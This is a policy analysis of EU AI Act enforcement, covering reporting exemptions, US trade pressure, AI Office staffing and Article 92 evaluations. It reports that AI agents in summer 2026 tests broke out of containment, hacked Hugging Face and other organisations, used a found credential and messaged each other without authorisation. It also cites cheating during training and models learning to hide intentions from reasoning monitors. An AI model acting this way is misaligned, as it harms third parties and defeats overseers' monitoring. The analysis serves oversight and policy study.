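The companies may not have had to report any of the summer's break-ins, because Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model enters the market. The same exemption came up over Mythos Preview. Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Lawyers made a similar argument in October, according to Constantin.

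Küsters regards the gap as structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts AI with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as certified ones. He wants the Commission to close the gap through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting mechanism.

Recital 115 of the EU AI Act offers one answer to this argument. It states that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Testing is part of development, so the drafters seem to have had more in mind than accidents involving customers. But a recital helps courts interpret the articles and can't override them. This one could also refer to further development of a model that is already on the market, which would be consistent with the exemption.

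The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests probably don't count as such testing just because the agents accidentally escaped into the real world. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and both companies planned to keep their tests inside one.

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act applies to models a company uses only internally, unless the company developed and used them solely for scientific research. It acknowledges that the question is still open. The argument is of limited help to the Commission because OpenAI describes its prototype as a model that a small number of staff used for internal research, which is close to the exception Apollo Research accepts.

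The Commission's rule on shared pre-training runs might bring the prototypes under the Act after all. If OpenAI built its prototype on the same run as a commercial model, the two could legally be the same model, which would already have been on the market. OpenAI has said only that the prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Office could settle this by asking OpenAI whether the prototype shares a pre-training run with a commercial model.

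Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would avoid the question of whether the break-in was a reportable incident. The Code requires signatories to assess and limit risks throughout a model's development, and companies usually test a model's hacking skills to make that assessment. A company that runs such tests without securing them has arguably done part of its risk assessment badly. But a company could reply that the exemption, if it applies, removes all the Act's duties for that period, and that a voluntary code cannot restore them.

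The Commission's case is much stronger where a commercial model was involved, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on the market.

| Company | Commercial models involved | Unreleased models involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, in a smaller role | A research prototype, which did most of the hacking |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | A research prototype |
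| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | None reported |

The dates of the tests therefore matter. The exemption could apply if Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 in April before putting it on sale, but its wording would not cover the same test run a week after the launch. Anthropic has not published a date for each incident. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, but it is the same model as Fable 5, which was on the market from 9 June.

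OpenAI can argue that its commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mattered little. The prototype led the attack, and one of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential it had found on the shared message board. These facts may well reduce OpenAI's responsibility under the Act but wouldn't remove it, because the GPT-5.6 Sol agents also broke into Hugging Face's systems themselves.

Meta might have the weakest claim to the exemption, since the only model in its case is one it has released. But as a non-signatory, it also has the loosest reporting duty, and it can argue that a break-in that caused none of the harms listed in the Act is not a serious incident.

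### The public reports beside the template

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account that answers most of the questions in the Commission's template. Anthropic published its account six days after finding the incidents. OpenAI gave the basic facts within a day and published its full report on 26 August, about five weeks later.

| Item in the template | OpenAI's public account | Anthropic's public account |
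|---|---|---|
| Dates | A timeline to the minute | The month of the earliest case, and exact dates for the discovery |
| Harm and victims | Names Hugging Face and Modal, but not a third company | Describes the harm, but names none of the three organisations |
| Chain of events | In great detail | A few paragraphs for each case |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed prototype | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed prototype |
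| Evidence | Extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages | A description, and a promise to release one redacted transcript |
| Response | A long plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response | A shorter list of changes |
| Recommendations to authorities | None apparent | None |
| Root cause | Four patterns of misbehaviour, and weaknesses in containment | An open internet connection and a false instruction to the model |
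| Related patterns | Cheating and unauthorised messages that grew more common during training | Six affected runs out of 141,006 |

A formal report from either company would have added little about what the agents did, but it would have given the AI Office the victims' names and locations. The companies had good reason to keep these out of public documents. Anthropic held back most transcripts to protect the organisations its models had hacked. With these details, the AI Office could have warned national authorities in the countries concerned. In November the Commission asked about victims in the EU, but the public accounts don't show which victims, if any, were there.

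The question about the number of incidents also goes beyond the public reports. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in ten days before it confirmed the wiki incident, although its leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. A regulator would therefore naturally ask whether there had been other incidents.

OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. But Fortune notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it had responded to such warnings. The AI Office can ask about those earlier months, and complete answers would be among the most useful things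 it learned from the affair.

OpenAI's new protocol for misbehaving models will settle who can stop a test, isolate a system and notify affected parties, but the published description doesn't mention telling a regulator such as the EU AI Office. When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks, which might cover telling regulators.

The November question about monitoring may be the most important one for safety. OpenAI now relies heavily on automated systems that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Küsters is sceptical, citing research in which models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions, and the difficulty of finding a few alarming passages in millions of records without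 constant false alarms. If new models are becoming harder to monitor, OpenAI's main remedy will work less well on them. A company is unlikely to describe that weakness in full on its website, so this is the question where a confidential answer could add most to what is already public.

Meta has published very little that could be compared with the template. Its public statement covers the model's access to the internet, Irregular's mistake and the break-in, but omits the date, the victim and what Meta has changed since. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), a US Democrat, lists the main gaps: how Meta contained the model, whether it could detect unusual behaviour as it happened, and who approves weaker safeguards for a test. Almost any answer Meta gave the AI Office on these points would be new information, but no public source shows that the AI Office has asked.

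## Pressure from the United States government

While the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, the American government was campaigning against European technology rules. It had opposed the Code before the Commission published it, and it was threatening tariffs over other EU laws. In June 2026 it had also briefly required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's best models. Only the opposition to the Code directly concerned what companies tell the AI Office, though news reports often treat these disputes as one.

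| Date | What the US government did | Target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Sent the Commission a letter of complaint | The Code and the AI Act |
| August 2025 | Threatened tariffs and limits on chip sales | Digital taxes and platform rules |
| December 2025 | Threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies | EU rules on digital commerce |
| 12 June 2026 | Ordered Anthropic to get an export licence for two models | Foreign users of American models |
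| 24 July 2026 | Threatened a tariff after the EU fined Google | Fines on American technology companies |
| September 2026 | Urged other G20 countries to avoid the EU's approach | EU regulation of AI |
| Autumn 2026 | Blocked a French plan for the G7 | Sharing of information on AI risks |

### The letter against the Code

The US Mission to the EU sent a letter criticizing the EU's code of practice for AI models while experts were still drafting it. In *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported on 25 April that the letter had gone to the European Commission and several European governments, and that the Mission opposed adopting the draft as it then stood.

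According to *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, the Mission wrote in a letter that the Code was excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act until the EU addressed American concerns. The letter isn't public, so these details come from one anonymous source, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had arrived.

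The request for a pause mattered more than the complaints about the Code. The Code only spells out duties that the Act already imposes, so a lighter Code would have led to less detailed documents. A pause would have left the AI Office with no legal right to any documents.

The Commission refused (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*). The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, as planned. But the Commission published the final Code in July, missing its own deadline of 2 May, which fell a week after the letter became public. An AI Office official told Euronews that several participants had asked for longer consultations (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official didn't name them, so the US government could have been among them, but there is no record that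 it was.

### The wider fight over technology rules

The US government has said far less in public about the Code than about two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology platforms can treat competitors and customers. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the US Trade Representative to scrutinise both laws, according to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*.

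The fines that followed explain some of the anger. In 2025, the EU fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million, Elon Musk's social network X €120 million and Google €2.95 billion (Fortune, 2025). In December, the Trade Representative's office named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

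On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, for favouring its own search services and restricting app developers. The next day, Trump wrote that he expected the EU to reverse its penalties entirely and that he would impose "a substantial TARIFF", as Axios' *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat* (2026) reports. He also announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US act against foreign trade practices it considers unfair.

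The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, replied that the EU fully embraced dialogue but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines*). In August, this time about a law on companies' supply chains, the Commission repeated that this autonomy was not "up for negotiation" (S&P Global, 2026, *US seeks further changes to EU due diligence law*).

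Trump was complaining about fines on Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, not about the AI Act, under which the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone over a general-purpose model. The 25 American lawmakers who had asked him for an investigation days earlier wanted it to cover the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The threat could still have made the Commission more cautious about the AI Act, since another large fine on an American company might have set off the same reaction.

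The United States appears not to have imposed any tariff over digital rules by early December. On 25 November, the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, but Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) gives the reason as excess manufacturing capacity. The investigation into that capacity had begun in March, four months before the Google fine. The rate also matches the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal between the US and the EU.

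American officials have also criticised EU regulation of AI directly. In April 2026, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said that the bloc should rethink how it regulates large technology companies if it wanted to compete in AI, according to DigiconAsia's *US envoy urges EU to ease tech regulation for AI competitiveness* (2026). At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in early September, the administration urged other countries to avoid the European approach. Musk, whose company xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, told the summit that new things are "generally default illegal" in the EU. This describes the rules for AI models poorly, because a company can release a model without anyone's approval.

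Virkkunen, who was also at the summit, told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the contrast was less stark because the US often addresses very similar concerns through state laws and court cases. Her point holds for safety frameworks, since California already requires the largest developers to publish one.

### Control over American models and what others learn about them

The export order of June 2026 affected Europe's access more than any speech did, though it lasted only 18 days. The administration has since set up a quieter form of control. According to Axios, a voluntary framework can give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days to review them before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. He said the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

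American officials may therefore have a model for a month before it launches, while the AI Office can only expect a report about it by launch day. The White House does not plan to publish its framework, but the AI Office might still learn something about the American review from OpenAI's Model Report. If the review influenced Astra's release in any way, OpenAI should disclose that in the report, unless American national security law required a redaction.

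The US government has also closed off a possible source of information besides the companies. In the autumn of 2026, France proposed that the G7 countries coordinate their safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about risks and incidents through a new working group. The Trump administration blocked the plan, as Echikson and Bologa (2026) report in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*. The EU takes part in G7 meetings, so it might have learned through this group what American testers had found. Without the group, the AI Office depends more on what the developers choose to tell it.

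### Washington's case

American complaints about cost are plausible, but the figures are rough. ICLE, a policy centre, told the Trade Representative that the AI Act costs major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. It expects the indirect costs, such as delayed launches and forgone research, to be much higher. Steptoe estimates that compliance with the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act costs up to $50 billion a year, but it assumes that companies spend 2% of their global revenue on it.

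Neither number measures the cost of reporting to the AI Office. A company can reuse existing reports in its Model Report, so the paperwork probably costs little compared with the testing behind it, and the leading developers did much of that testing before the Code existed. The cost is likely to be a greater burden for a company such as Meta, which would have to explain its own methods from scratch, or for a smaller developer whose first model passes the threshold.

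The second complaint is that EU rules work as trade barriers. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) makes this argument about the Digital Markets Act. Applied to AI, the argument would roughly be that the threshold of 10^25 operations is formally neutral, but Europe has few developers of leading models, so European politicians can impose duties that fall almost entirely on foreign companies. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* agrees that the Act will overwhelmingly police non-European companies. The large Chinese developers also haven't signed the Code, so American signatories have promised the AI Office more than some of their main competitors have.

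A rule can fall mostly on American companies without discriminating against them, because most of the companies that build the most advanced models are American. Discrimination would be easier to show if the AI Office were more lenient with European or Chinese developers in the same position. The requests of August 2026 went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which is some evidence against such leniency. But the terms of the safety questions are confidential, so outsiders can't compare how the office treated Mistral and OpenAI.

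The argument about sensitive information bears most directly on Model Reports. On 23 July 2026, Greer accused the Commission of "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). He was talking about Google's Android and search services, and no American official is known to have publicly made the same accusation about the AI Office.

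The security argument against giving the AI Office full Model Reports would be easy to make. A full report describes every protection a company has against theft, the known limits of its safeguards, and its development plans for the next six months. A spy who got into the AI Office's files could read this about several American companies at once. The Act's confidentiality rules forbid officials to disclose such material, but a spy could still steal it. The Code's exception for national security laws helps a company only if an American law forbids it to give the AI Office the information.

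This seems a good argument for limiting how many people can open the files, and perhaps for having officials read the most dangerous details on the company's premises. It is a weaker argument against reporting, because a regulator given only public information would have to judge safety from the system card.

### Did the pressure change what companies deliver?

Within about three months of the American letter, six of the seven large developers had signed all or part of the Code that their government opposed. These signatures are the best evidence that the pressure didn't make the companies less cooperative. In May 2025, an AI Office official had called American companies "very proactive" and seen no change in their attitude under the new administration, but couldn't say whether they were likely to sign (Kroet). The official had an interest in sounding positive, but the later signatures fit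 the description.

Meta refused to sign, but Joel Kaplan had already announced in February 2025, two months before the reported letter, that the company would not sign the draft as it then stood. Meta may have felt safer refusing because it expected Washington's support, but no source documents this, and Kaplan gave other reasons.

The tariff threat did not visibly stop enforcement. The Commission's powers took effect nine days after Trump's post, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, a month after the post. However, the Office chose the gentlest kind of request and did not publish the recipients' names. That could reflect nervousness about Washington, but it also fits the policy of trying dialogue first, which the Commission had announced before the fine on Google.

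There is better evidence that political pressure affected the drafting of the Code, although it doesn't show how much of that pressure came from the American government. In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act complained that the third draft made some mandatory duties look voluntary. They feared that the EU was weakening its rules in response to lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). The following month, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in a report that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

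The third draft came out before the US Mission's reported letter, so the letter can't explain what the lawmakers disliked about that draft. Company lobbying is a more direct explanation, and the companies had obvious reasons of their own to want lighter duties. The letter could have influenced changes between the third draft and the final text, but no source links a particular change to it. The final Code still requires unredacted frameworks, random samples of test results and forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the drafters had not given in.

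The clearest documented case of trade pressure slowing EU enforcement is an antitrust fine on Google. In September 2025, the Commission reportedly held back the fine because of concerns about Trump's reaction, while it was waiting for the US to cut tariffs on cars. The Hill, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to questions from the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. The Commission imposed the fine later that month. So trade officials can delay a decision against an American company, at least briefly. No similar delay has been reported under the AI Act so far, but one might occur if the AI Office proposed a large fine.

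A company could also cite American policy as a reason to withhold documents from the AI Office. None of the seven companies is known to have done so. Anthropic came closest when it said that it was expanding access to Mythos in consultation with the US government, but that concerned who could use the model. The lack of public examples is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because if a company had redacted a Model Report under American law, the redaction would be as confidential as the report.

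Companies can welcome the pressure and still comply. After the July fine, Google said it appreciated the "engagement by the administration and U.S. government", according to TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, but it remained a signatory of the Code. Companies could also keep sending the required documents but write them less candidly because they expect Washington to defend them. The AI Office official who complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant may have been seeing this. But fear of lawsuits and ordinary commercial caution would produce the same behaviour, and outsiders cannot tell which is the cause.

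### The 2026 revision of the AI Act

The American letter had asked the EU to pause the whole Act, and later that year the EU considered pausing parts of it. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported on 7 November that this followed months of pressure from large American cloud companies, the Trump administration and European technology groups. The Commission then proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) describes concerns about European competitiveness as the main motive.

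The amending law of July 2026 moved most of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. Uuk notes, for example, that certain organisations that use high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. The law did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them, and it widened the AI Office's remit.

American pressure probably contributed to the delay, but the EU doesn't seem to have acted mainly to please Washington. It relaxed the rules that European banks, manufacturers and energy companies had also complained about, and kept the chapter that mostly binds American developers. If pleasing the US government had been its main aim, it would more likely have done the reverse. American companies that sell high-risk systems benefit from the extra time, but they still have to provide all the same documents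 on their most advanced models.

### Hopes after the midterm elections

In November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, EU officials had so far failed to persuade Trump to join a global agreement on AI, but hoped he would be easier to bring in now that he was weakened. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example of a cross-border incident that is likely to recur.

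The hopes may exceed what Congress can do. Trump keeps his powers over trade and foreign policy and can veto legislation, so he could still threaten tariffs over an AI Act fine or block another plan like the French one. Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, whom Echikson and Bologa quote, thinks constraints at home could even make Trump more active abroad. The clearest immediate change is that Jim Jordan, a Republican who has repeatedly attacked EU technology rules, will lose his post as chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. The committee's Democrats have defended European governments' right to regulate illegal content, but that is a different subject from AI safety.

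The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the election can't yet have changed what any company sends the AI Office. It could matter later if Democratic leaders pass the AI safety rules they are working on. If federal law required American companies to report test results or incidents, they would produce more of this material at home, and US officials would find it harder to argue that the EU's requests were unreasonable.

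## Whether the AI Office can check what it is told

Nearly everything the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. Providers calculate their own training compute, run and score their own safety tests, and write the answers to formal requests. Signatories must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, but the companies usually choose those evaluators and decide how much they can see. The Office can look for contradictions in these documents and compare one company's account with another's. To find out whether a test result is correct, it needs access to the model and specialists who can test it.

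### About 40 specialists

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

Later counts are hard to reconcile. In late July, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would have more than doubled the unit, but a New York Times article from late September, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still gave a figure of about 40. Either most of the 38 already worked there, or the new staff had not arrived.

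A staff of forty is small for the job. The unit has to follow models from seven large American companies and many others, and Anthropic's public system card for a single model is more than 300 pages long. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the Office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". One of them, Axel Voss, said in the autumn that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like.

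Pay makes it harder to hire more specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from the Office's early days, found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job postings. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Office had attracted researchers from Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, but at the time it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating general-purpose models. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December, and it is not clear whether the Office has since filled it.

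The Office also uses external evaluators, who can supply skills it lacks. But according to The Next Web, in the months before August these evaluators had as much trouble as the Office getting access to some models, including Mythos. The Commission's non-binding action plan on cybersecurity and AI, presented on 7 July, proposes a new EU evaluation capability. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) calls this the plan's most important proposal for developers of advanced models.

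The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, published tests of Mythos Preview's hacking skills within six days, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises the work of an analyst named Farrell, who recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. The EU has had those powers since August, so it now mainly lacks the expertise.

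### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members serve for two years, and most work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and so know what a good Model Report should contain.

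The panel advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as having systemic risk. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. Every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality, so the Office could presumably consult them on documents it can't publish. But most members have other jobs and can't take over the staff's routine reading.

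On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The European Commission has published the topics but no conclusions, so outsiders don't know whether the panel sent an alert or what it recommended.

The second topic affects how far the Office can trust the reports it receives. Companies rely partly on a model's written reasoning to judge whether it is behaving well. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, reported that this reasoning had become harder to monitor. If the reasoning is a poor guide to what a model is doing, a company could report its findings honestly and still be wrong, and the Office could not detect the mistake by reading the report.

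### How an Article 92 evaluation works

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds on which the AI Office can test a model itself. The Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, and it can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the company before requesting access.

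A vague answer to a formal request for information can therefore give the Office grounds to evaluate a model. The Office could also evaluate a model such as Mythos 5 on the second ground, without waiting for an answer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the power it governs took effect.

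The Commission starts by adopting a decision that states what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. It can set minimum technical requirements, so a company can't comply on paper with a connection too slow for serious testing. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can include:

- an API, the connection through which software sends a model requests and receives its answers;
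- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with the model.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and for more if needed. The company must also remove any limits that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation. Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests could well count as such limits, since they hide what the model can do. ENISA, by comparison, may use Mythos 5 only for defence.

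The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of what the testers do. A company could use such logs to learn which dangers worry the Office and train its next model on similar questions.

The Office's staff can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission can pick members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose people from a list drawn up after an open call, or hire evaluators through procurement. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the company or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

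The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best candidates. METR and Apollo Research know the leading models well because they work with the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but doesn't ban them. The Commission could therefore still appoint these organisations, but it should expect objections.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess how they protect information before appointing them. The secrecy rules still apply if a case leads towards a fine. A company defending itself may see the documents the Commission relies on, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file. The company's own employees may not, which matters if the file contains evidence from a competitor or customer.

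An evaluation could lead the Commission to keep a model off the market or fine the company. The Commission can block the model before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds at first sight that the company has broken the Act. It has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and steps such as requests for information or access restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

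### An unused power

No Article 92 evaluation has become public. The Commission said in early December that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, so it had probably not demanded access to either company's models. A secret evaluation of another company's model is possible, but nothing suggests one.

The Commission may be following its own order of steps, since it was still assessing the two companies' replies. It may also lack the means to test models securely, since its planned platform for doing so is not due until the end of 2026. It would be unwise to ask for a model's weights if it can't store them safely. It could avoid that problem by testing on the company's own infrastructure, which the regulation allows.

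American law could be another obstacle. If the US government repeated its June export order during an evaluation, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and refusing the Commission, and it would probably obey its own government.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models also generally applies only after release, because the Act generally exempts earlier testing. Evaluating a commercial model could show whether it is dangerous now, but couldn't easily show how a research prototype escaped months earlier or whether staff ignored the warnings.

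### Whistleblowers and complaints

People inside the companies could tell the Office about those things. The Commission launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, eight months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. They can attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can ask them further questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

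If a company left a bad test result out of its Model Report, the Office could hardly tell from the report itself, but an employee who knew about the omission could reveal it by sending the Office a single document. McNeil adds that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, so it could follow up on a tip in person.

When the whistleblower tool opened, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a violation had no protection against retaliation, according to a quotation in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026. But most people who test the leading American models work in the United States, and the directive may be of little use to them if they lose their jobs.

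The complaint tool is open to anyone, including customers and campaign groups. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. A complaint must concern an AI system that the Office supervises directly, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. A user could complain about a chatbot, for example, but the tool does not seem designed for complaints that a company misled the Office about the underlying model, and most users would not know if a company had done so.

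Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have their own complaints channel. They must send a signed form, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* page rules out anonymous complaints. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before it closes the case without a fine. These companies can easily tell whether a provider has given them the required documentation. They know much less about the provider's safety tests, and a small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't replace.

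The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports or complaints it has received through any of these channels.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two private arrangements gave outside evaluators the kind of access that the AI Office could demand but apparently hasn't. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks.

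OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations, each working within an agreed scope.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to an employee's access or beyond |
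| Basis | The company's choice | The company's choice | A legal power, with fines for refusal |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Findings would be largely confidential |

Anthropic seems to give METR broader access, but OpenAI has let in more organisations, so it depends less on one group's judgment. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Scope matters a great deal in OpenAI's case because the company limited outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in to one week.

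Anthropic's comparison of evaluators with bank examiners is too generous, because bank examiners work for the regulator. METR has no duty to tell the AI Office anything, and the companies can presumably decline to renew the arrangements. The Office will still benefit, because anyone can read what the evaluators publish, and some of their other reports may reach the Office attached to a Model Report. If an evaluator's published findings contradicted a Model Report, the Office would have an obvious reason to use Article 92.

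### Hungary's plan for EU teams inside the companies

Hungary wants governments to do something similar. In October, it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join the companies' work during development and testing. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that these experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. On 1 December, Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued in Brussels that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments must take over such initiatives. He noted that Amodei had made similar proposals.

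The plan's main attraction is its timing. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, when the AI Office has the least information and perhaps no authority. An EU expert present at those tests might have asked why agents meant to work separately were leaving each other messages.

It would also need a new law, since the Commission can currently keep a model off the EU market but has no clear power to stop an American company from developing one in California. The US government objects even to European fines and would be very unlikely to accept a European veto over research in the US. A company could refuse and release its models in Europe later, or not at all. Staffing would be hard too, since six people at each of the seven American companies would add up to 42, about as many as the whole safety unit has now. Officials who sat in on a company's decisions for years might also become reluctant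 to criticise them.

A more modest version seems feasible, in which EU experts would have employee-level access to models already on the market but no power to stop development. Article 92 already allows such access for a particular evaluation, though probably not as a permanent posting.

### Verifying compute and test results

In an open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as figures for compute use and evaluation results, according to Uuk. They also ask EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

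Checking compute would matter most for a model near the threshold of 10^25 operations, where a small error could change whether the stricter duties apply. The largest American models are so far above the threshold that an exact figure would change little. Training records could also show whether two releases come from the same pre-training run, and so whether a company had to submit a separate Model Report. The company keeps most of those records. Its cloud supplier could confirm them, but Article 91 lets the Office question only the model's provider.

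Verifying test results would be more useful for safety and probably more expensive. Some of the strongest results depend on internal tools and large computing budgets, so the Office couldn't repeat every test in a 300-page report. But if it reran a few tests, chosen without warning, companies would have a good reason to report all of them carefully. A rerun might still give a different result for innocent reasons, such as the company having since updated the model, so the Office would need enough expertise to distinguish these cases from misleading reports.

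The letter's demand is less radical than Hungary's, because the implementing regulation already provides for most of the access needed. The main obstacle is a lack of money and staff.

### A public list of safety decisions

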